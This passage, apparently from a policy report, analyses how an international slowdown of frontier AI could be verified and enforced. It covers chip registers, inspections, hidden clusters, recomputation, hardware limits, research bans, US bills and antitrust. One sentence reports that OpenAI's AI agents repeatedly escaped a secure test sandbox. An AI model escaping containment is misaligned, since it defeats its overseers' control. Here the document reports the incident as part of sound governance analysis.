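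Governments would also have to find the millions of chips already in use. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, and bring it into a declared facility. The country would then have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

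Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has secretly sent 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 300 entries from the register at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

A count only proves where the chips were that day. If someone removed the 1,000 chips just after an inspection and the next inspection was 90 days later, they could do a great deal of training in between. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend cameras pointed at the chips and controls at the gates, which nuclear treaties have used. These would reveal the removal within hours or days.

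### Chips that nobody has declared

Registers and cameras cover only chips that somebody has reported. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, as AI needs less compute, verification will fail first at finding unreported chips. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the detail concerned monitoring chips whose location inspectors already know.

Sales records narrow the search for hidden chips. According to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and researchers can trace 15.7 million of them to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't show where they are, and Epoch AI's map of individual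 sites covers only 15% of them, partly because it looks only for large sites. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally.

Satellites are good at finding large data centres because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container. In the one open study behind this estimate, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but nobody was trying to hide the buildings in the study. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that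 hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A constant load of 10 megawatts is obvious to the company supplying it, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A foreign inspector would also need the host country to hand over the records.

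The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites that a country has not declared. The host must admit the team within 24 hours, and in the meantime other countries may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Since the world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, inspectors could not search at random and would need good information first.

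A serious weakness of the draft is that the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of its own territory, because the inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based this part of the draft, gives a country no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no country has ever requested one. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side would still have no proof of a violation.

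National intelligence would be the remaining option. The draft lets the United States and China run their own verification efforts, using all the information the technical body collects, and forbids members to interfere with one another's satellites and similar methods. Arms control treaties have banned such interference since the 1970s. Intelligence is probably the best available way to find a government's secret project, but its effectiveness is hard to judge because agencies do not publish what they can detect.

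### How long a hidden cluster needs

The size of a hidden cluster determines how quickly inspectors must find it. Suppose it has 1,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. In a day the cluster performs

1,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^22 operations.

It would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, and 10^25 in about 290. Scher and colleagues assume instead that the chips use numbers with half as many bits and run at half their top speed for such numbers, which shortens the time to 10^24 to 11.7 days.

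| Chips in the cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP, calculation above | Time to 10^24 FLOP, MIRI estimate | MIRI target for finding such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days | Day 100 |

MIRI's targets leave little time. Meeting them also depends on the host government honestly looking for the chips, with access to sales records and the power to search buildings. If that government were hiding 1,000 chips itself, finding them within ten days would take a lot of luck.

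However, a developer could cross a legal limit without gaining a decisive advantage. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would take 1,000 chips almost eight years, 10,000 chips about 290 days, and 100,000 chips about 29 days. At today's frontier, then, most hidden clusters large enough to be dangerous are ones that satellites have some chance of finding.

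Better training methods would reduce the computation needed. The next table shows how long 1,000 hidden chips would need to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The threefold and sixfold rates are the estimates of yearly efficiency gains given earlier, and the 1.5-fold rate is an assumed rate under a research ban that works fairly well.

| Years from now | 1.5-fold yearly gains | Threefold yearly gains | Sixfold yearly gains |
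|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,894 days | 2,894 days | 2,894 days |
| 1 | 1,929 days | 965 days | 482 days |
| 2 | 1,286 days | 322 days | 80 days |
| 3 | 857 days | 107 days | 13 days |

Suppose other countries need six months to become confident that the cluster exists and two more to act. At the sixfold rate, they would be in time if the training began a year from now, but not if it began in two years. At the threefold rate, they would have about one year longer. With an effective research ban, they would still be in time if it began in three years, so restricting research helps detection as much as better satellites would.

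A cheat could also leave the chips switched off until new methods reduced the computing needed for training. At the sixfold rate, the quickest plan for 1,000 chips would be to wait about 18 months and then train for about seven. The model would be ready in about two years, instead of the eight needed if training started immediately, and for most of that time there would be no heat or power use to detect. The plan assumes that the cheat learns of each new method as it appears. If a research ban held gains to 1.5 times a year, the quickest plan would take more than five years.

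These times are for matching today's best models, and gaining a decisive lead would normally take longer. But a cheat might start from an existing model and train it further. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for such training, which 1,000 chips would reach in three days.

### What the declared chips are doing

A declared data centre is easy to find, but its operator can break the rules quickly. With 100,000 chips, it can do in seven hours what takes the hidden cluster a month. Switching the chips off would prevent this, and the MIRI draft requires it wherever inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. But that would also stop every permitted use, so governments would probably accept it only for a short time.

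The alternative is to account for the chips' time. The operator declares what each chip did, inspectors confirm as much of this as they can, and the operator then has to show that the unconfirmed time is too little for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would have to confirm nearly all of the work. If they confirmed 99% of the work of 100,000 chips, the remaining 1% would equal the output of the hidden cluster, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

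Inspectors can check a declaration by recomputation, which means repeating parts of the training. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code, data and settings. Inspectors choose some intervals, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and check that they get the same weights. If the operator had divided a run into 1,000 intervals and invented 50 of them, inspectors who repeated 60 at random would detect the fraud about 95% of the time, using 6% of the original computing.

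Verifying a declared training run proves that the declared work took place, but the chips may have done other work as well. Developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 operations may use 1.5 × 10^25. An operator who falsely claimed to have repeated calculations could use the extra 5 × 10^24 operations for undeclared work. That is five times the MIRI limit of 10^24.

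Inspectors could also measure the chips' power use and network traffic without seeing any code. Training and ordinary use often produce different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could disguise training by running it perhaps 20% less efficiently. They suggest that inspectors first read the code for an approved task and record the pattern it produces, then visit again if later readings differ. This method is harder to fool, but inspectors would have to read the code again after every major change to the software.

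*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic on a cluster's network connections for later checking. If the device worked, it would give inspectors evidence that did not depend on the operator's own records. The design is schematic and does not address undeclared chips.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about ordinary inspection. It argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make it extremely hard to hide an unapproved run, and compares this to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. This seems right for a declared data centre where inspectors have that much access, but it does not help with data centres they don't know about.

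### Limits built into the hardware

Some proposals would make forbidden training difficult or impossible instead of detecting it. The simplest is to limit the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange adjustments to the model. Using a model to answer questions takes far fewer chips, and the text they send out is tiny compared with the data exchanged in training. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. This requires only existing equipment, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing the code.

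This would work against the largest training runs but would not enforce a limit as low as MIRI's. At the speed assumed above, one group of 128 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days. Developers could also rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempted answers between adjustments. Much of that work resembles ordinary use and could continue despite slow connections.

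Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine several such limits in what they call a "Compute Pause Button". Four of them concern the hardware:

- A cap would limit the amount of computing that chips could do.
- Offline licensing would make a chip stop working unless an authority renewed its licence after a set time or number of operations.
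- Fixed sets would restrict which chips could work together.
- Model locking would restrict how people could deploy a finished model.

The plan also includes chip registers, checks on customers, export controls and production quotas. Al Ramiah and colleagues say the system would fail if any of its three parts (technical limits, tracking and law) were missing. They accept that some of the hardware is not ready.

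Al Ramiah and colleagues mention limits from other proposals, such as 10^20 operations a second for a cluster and 10^25 operations for a training run. A cluster running at exactly the first limit would reach the second in about 28 hours. A cap on speed would therefore need to be combined with an expiring licence or some other control on total operations.

Most of these functions need a part of the chip that its owner cannot alter. Chips such as the H100 have some security features, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these would withstand a government that had physical access to the chip. A quicker solution might be a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. One version puts a small secure processor beside the AI chip and seals both in a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could report what the chip was doing, limit its connections or prevent it from running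 without a licence. Scher and Thiergart think developing a version that only reported location might take one to two years, and producing it and fitting it to existing chips might take another.

Each side would need to be sure that the other had not built in a secret way to bypass the device. Inspectors would also have to find existing chips before they could fit devices to them, so hardware limits would not solve the problem of hidden clusters. Their main benefit would be to make a long agreement cheaper and less intrusive. A pause that began in 2027 would have to rely on people, cameras and cables rather than on such devices.

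### Research and the people who do it

Much AI research needs so few chips that a search for hardware would not reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP, to create around half of the methods behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s can do that much computing in under four days, and the MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 without monitoring.

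Scher suggests that inspectors, or software acting on their behalf, review the code for training runs on monitored chips to catch new methods in use. A secret team could evade this review by applying its discoveries only on hidden chips.

Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify a research ban, and those that are ready now mostly depend on people. Inspectors could interview researchers and officials, as chemical weapons inspectors are already allowed to do. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could supervise. Inspectors could also track where experts work and place full-time auditors in organisations whose permitted research is close to the forbidden kind. Scher includes lie detectors as a source of hints, but the scientific evidence that they work is poor.

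Whistleblowers could reveal projects that inspectors had no reason to suspect. The MIRI draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and count mistreating them as a violation. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward might work for AI, though Scher and colleagues worry that governments would see it as paying their citizens for disloyalty.

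Whistleblowing becomes much less likely as a project shrinks. Suppose each member of staff has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 staff, about the number of authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, there is an 87% chance that at least one reports it that year. With 20 staff, the chance is 18%. Both figures are probably too high for a secret government programme, which would choose loyal people and tell many of them very little.

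Automated AI research makes such small projects more plausible. Software on monitored chips could scan AI systems' prompts and outputs and block work on better AI. Companies already scan for other prohibited uses, and closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer objections than closely monitoring a person. But running a model takes few chips, so scanning would give real assurance only if it covered nearly all chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research.

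Most companies and scientists obey the law, and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that a research ban might therefore reduce work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

### Keeping other secrets safe

Inspectors who learned enough to catch a violation could also learn secrets they didn't need to know, mainly the models' weights, military uses and companies' methods. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in arms control. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures a government would guard its AI code as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

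Recomputation carries the greatest risk of leaking weights, because inspectors need complete copies of the model. The usual proposal is a data centre that both sides trust, which would repeat the work and report only whether it matched the declaration. Neither side could let the other build it alone. Nvidia's H100 can run programs in a protected area that hides data from the machine's owner, but Nvidia did not design this protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. Until something better exists, inspectors could work at the operator's own site. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from places where they review training.

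For military uses, both MIRI documents suggest keeping AI chips away from other computers, and Scher and Thiergart also want them away from sensitive bases. An inspector could then visit the chips without seeing anything else. The MIRI draft also allows more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Militaries probably wouldn't agree without this, but it would make those sites the most attractive places to cheat. Limits on connections would work well at these sites because checking a cable reveals little about the work.

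Automated reviewers might protect companies' methods best. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only violations to inspectors, such as the use of a forbidden training method. Inspectors would need to know that the system had reviewed the real code and that nobody had found a way to fool it. Alternatively, human inspectors could live at the site and have limited contact with their own governments.

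Verification could also harm people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Scher warns that governments could suppress political opponents or legitimate science with tools meant for monitoring researchers. Interviews and whistleblower programmes carry less of this risk than software that records everything an employee does on a computer.

Rivals might trust the equipment more if they developed it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped later arms control negotiations. An equivalent for AI could begin with one data centre in each country running ordinary models. Each side would try to cheat, and the other would try to catch it.

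### What a consortium would add

A consortium's own researchers would know which training methods were new and how much compute a given capability currently required, so they would recognise things that other inspectors might miss. For example, they might be the first to notice that a company's model was much better than its declared training could explain. They could also advise the technical body on when to lower a compute limit.

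The consortium would also have a good record of where experts worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. If most of them joined the consortium, inspectors would have fewer people to follow elsewhere, and if twenty specialists in one field suddenly left, that would be a useful warning.

Both advantages have limits. If 4,000 of the 5,000 joined, the remaining 1,000 would be enough for five teams the size of DeepSeek-V3's. A government planning to cheat could keep some of its best people at home from the start, so there would be no departure to notice. An inspectorate could also hire former company researchers and require employers to report where experts worked.

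A joint laboratory would have no special way to find undeclared chips. It would depend on the same sales records, satellites and informants as an inspectorate, and its members might withhold intelligence to protect their sources. Its record of experts would also become less useful as AI systems took over more of the research.

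## Binding companies through national law

Somebody must have the legal power to stop a forbidden training run when inspectors find one. A treaty does not normally provide that power, because it binds states, while companies own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers. Each member of a consortium would therefore have to write its commitments into domestic law, with licences, inspections and penalties for companies.

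### From a treaty to an order

In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve the treaty. Congress would then have to pass a statute, since American courts often refuse to enforce a treaty against private parties without one, and only a statute can create a crime. The statute would forbid training above the limit without a licence, name an agency to enforce the ban, and let inspectors enter data centres and read records. The agency would write the detailed rules, such as how to count operations when a company trains a model in stages. It could order a company to stop a training run only once those rules were in place, and could ask a court to punish the company if it refused.

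Ratifying a treaty and passing the laws that apply it to companies can take years. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the Senate approved it only in April 1997, and Congress passed the statute that applies it to companies in October 1998. Passing national bans before the treaty, as in MAGIC's plan, would avoid much of this delay, but the first countries to legislate would be restraining their own companies with no guarantee that others would follow.

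The penalties would also have to be large. Suppose a company expects to gain $50 billion from a forbidden model and thinks inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it. If it could keep the model after paying a fine, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion to make cheating unprofitable. If the government also made it delete the model, a fine above $50 billion would be enough. With deletion and a 90% chance of detection, the fine would only have to exceed about $5.6 billion. Good inspections and the power to order deletion would therefore deter cheating better than very high fines, although deletion works only if nobody has kept a copy.

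Under an exclusive consortium, the statute would end frontier research at private laboratories but would not necessarily close the companies. They could probably keep selling existing models and building smaller ones. Their researchers could apply to the consortium or move to permitted work, but continuing frontier research elsewhere in a member state would be illegal. Researchers who left for a non-member country would take valuable knowledge with them, so governments might want to restrict such moves. In the United States, a ban on publishing new methods would face First Amendment challenges.

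Investors would lose much of what they paid for, because these companies' value depends heavily on future models. The US constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. A general ban on large training runs might not count as a taking, but seizing data centres or handing a company's model weights to a consortium might well. Forethought's plan would reduce investors' losses by hiring existing companies as contractors and selling them shares in the project.

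### The order of June 2026

The US government has shown that it can act quickly against an AI company. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order earlier in June had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the result has worked rather like one, as Lawfare's title suggests.

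The episode shows that a determined government can act without a new statute, but it is much weaker evidence that a government could stop training. Export controls restrict the transfer of technology abroad or to foreign nationals. They could keep a laboratory's foreign employees away from a model, which would be disruptive, but they do not directly forbid an American company from training a model in its own data centre for its own use.

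Customers also notice at once when a company withdraws a model, so compliance with such an order is easy to see, whereas outsiders cannot see whether a training run has stopped. A company barred from releasing its newest model loses revenue, which might eventually slow it down. In the meantime, it can still use the model to write code, run experiments and help build the next one, so a ban on release does not restrict automated AI research.

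The order also applied only to Anthropic, so its rivals could carry on. In August the White House met the leading developers to end the confusion about its rules, and the meeting produced a new voluntary framework for testing models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy of the rules. Unpublished rules would be a poor basis for an international agreement, because other countries could not check whether the United States was applying them.

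### Amodei's three steps

The best-known plan for slowing the companies down starts with voluntary action. In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
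3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step came with a commitment, which Anthropic made voluntarily and which applies only to Anthropic. Amodei wants governments to require the same of other companies. He says some forms of coordination in the second step are legally difficult and will need government support. The third step is a matter for governments. The principles for legislation that Amodei published in November would add risk assessments, testing and audits. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by then.

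These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished products. Unlike an inspector outside the building, they could find out what the chips were running. Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and backs that requirement with heavy fines. He thinks AI evaluators without such backing will end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Pay is part of the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of that to apply for one eventually. If evaluators earn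 comparable salaries, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He also quotes the critic SE Gyges, who says that METR, an evaluator Amodei names as an example, has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke.

Evaluators' access to AI companies is still useful, despite the weaknesses of relying on a company's invitation. A government could charge all developers a fee to pay the evaluators, forbid evaluators to take jobs at companies they had recently assessed, and let them report violations directly to a regulator. They would then be useful to an inspectorate even if they had no power to stop a training run. Without a regulator, evaluators who discovered that a company was breaking its promise to slow down could tell only the company and the press.

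### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

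- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers training, unlike the June order. But the accord does not limit how capable a model may become or how fast a company may advance, so an auditor could confirm that every control was working at a company advancing as fast as it could. The outside auditor also need not have the continuing access that Amodei wants for embedded evaluators.

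The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, although its text leaves open whether governments will eventually turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

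*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since gone further, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) The deadline puts pressure on companies, particularly after what happened to Anthropic in June, but a company that hires an auditor in time can still train whatever it likes.

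### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | What the government could block | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
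| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan's revised version) | Models it considers dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The release of any advanced model it has not approved | A full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Dangerous models, and capability growth faster than a limit it sets | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for unintended actions that harm others |

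Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. That would make the approach more predictable, but because the Act covers release, it would leave training and internal use as unrestricted as the June order did. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a slowdown would need, because it would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow and place its own evaluators where they could check compliance. This also answers part of Karpf's criticism.

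Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. By then, if algorithmic efficiency kept improving sixfold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 7 × 10^24. The regulator would also have to choose how to measure growth, and every current candidate metric, including perplexity, has serious flaws. None of the three bills would prohibit frontier research outside a joint laboratory, so an exclusive consortium would require a much stronger law than any now before Congress.

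The Trump administration is a bigger obstacle to regulation than public opinion. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and most Republicans have sided with him.

### Why rivals may not agree to slow down

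Until Congress acts, companies could try to agree on a slower pace among themselves. Antitrust law makes this risky because it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal almost automatically. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. An agreement to set a common safety test might pass under this rule, but an agreement to release better products more slowly looks much like limiting output.

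Companies that agree to slow down for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that defended a slowdown by saying that racing was too dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

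Paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four named plaintiffs filed the case in a federal court in California on 18 September, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. Public praise for a rival's essay is thin evidence of a binding agreement, so the case may well fail. A signed promise not to exceed a shared limit would be much better evidence, so the lawsuit gives companies a reason to avoid the kind of agreement a slowdown needs.

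The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. OpenAI has stopped some work on its own. Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure 'sandbox' again* (2026) reported on 26 September that the company was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. This suggests that a developer will sometimes accept delays when its own systems misbehave. But a company can end its own pause without anyone else's agreement, and its competitors can keep training in the meantime.

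For an agreement between rivals, the companies could seek several kinds of permission:

| Permission | Who gives it | Protection from government action | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter or opinion on a specific plan | The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Some, while the agency's view lasts | None |
| An exemption from antitrust law | Congress | Yes, within its terms | Yes, within its terms |
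| A law that sets the limit itself | Congress | Yes, for obeying the law | Yes, for obeying the law |

Amodei suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin giving the public more confidence. Both may be right, because talking about safety methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a pace. An agency's waiver would not bind private plaintiffs such as the four in California. Only Congress could reliably protect companies from such suits, and even then other countries' competition laws would apply.

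Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another would leave competition law alone and have the government regulate frontier AI in advance. This last suggestion seems best for a real slowdown, because companies can obey a limit set by statute without agreeing on anything with each other. An exclusive consortium founded by treaty and statute would have the same advantage, as long as the statute clearly allowed rivals to combine their research.

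Congress seems unlikely to grant an antitrust exemption soon. Senators tried to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has since said "there is no world" in which he would exempt companies this powerful. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an exemption.

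### Money and the charge of capture

Companies also have strong financial reasons to keep going. Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its draft prospectus for a public share offering, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI said it would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay such prices expect rapid growth. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to weigh the public good against profit but does not oblige them to slow down.

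Spending on data centres would add to the pressure on governments to end a pause early or compensate the owners. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The figure covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Much of this would still fall due during a pause. The companies could use the chips to run existing models for customers during a pause on training, but demand for those models might not justify buildings planned around new ones.

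Given these incentives, many people suspect leading companies that ask for limits of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules end up protecting established companies instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to makers of new drugs designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market. It warns that Amodei's proposals would do the same to open-source AI, models that anyone can download. In June, he had argued for giving the government the power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The critics come from both parties. The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and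 Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse.

The details of the companies' proposals give the critics some support. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed each provision of OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules and found far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on measurements or thresholds. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is currently winning the race. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

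Amodei replies that Anthropic has long supported regulation despite such accusations, has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and accepted evaluators before anyone required them. Limits on frontier AI also fall mainly on the companies at the frontier. For example, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required less of small developers than of large ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

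The form of a limit determines whether it favours the leading company. Suppose one company's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and its rival's scores 80. A speed limit of 10 points a year for everyone keeps the leader 20 points ahead, while a fixed ceiling of 110 stops the leader there and lets the rival catch up. Amodei has written that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is true of the speed limit but not of the ceiling. Legislators should therefore be more suspicious when a leading company recommends a speed limit than when it accepts a ceiling. They could also judge each rule by its effects, since a limit can be good even if a company profits from it.

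An exclusive consortium would take frontier research away from every company, but somebody would have to run its laboratory, and the obvious candidates are the companies it replaced. If one of them won the contract, it would have no legal competitors, and its staff would know more about the technology than the officials supervising them. The founding governments would need to own the models and data centres, or at least have the right to replace the contractor, before they outlawed all other frontier research.

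## Bringing in the United States, China and other states

A national law binds only the companies its government can reach. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, Moonshot and DeepSeek could keep training models in China, and a company that disliked the American rules could try to move to another country. A restriction on frontier AI therefore needs the cooperation of several governments, though far fewer than the 193 in the United Nations.

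### Which states have to join

| What the state has | Main examples | What it could do from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | United States, China | Carry on with frontier training and take the lead |
| Factories for advanced chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Supply a rival project |
| Chipmaking machines and materials | Netherlands, Japan, Germany | Help a non-member build its own factories |
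| Large data centres | United States, China, the Gulf states, Malaysia | Rent computing power to companies that have to stop at home |

Only the United States and China have their own laboratories at or near the frontier. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of four to fourteen months.

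The United States has a large lead over China in compute. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their database and China had 15%. These figures are rough, because they describe March 2025 and cover only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. Liz Kendall said in her speech to London Tech Week that just five companies control 70% of global AI compute.

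Inspectors would need access to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which make most of the world's advanced chips, but China claims the island and would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state. An AI agreement could copy either of two existing arrangements. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities although Taiwan is not a member. Taiwan is not on Forethought's list of nine founding members.

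### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

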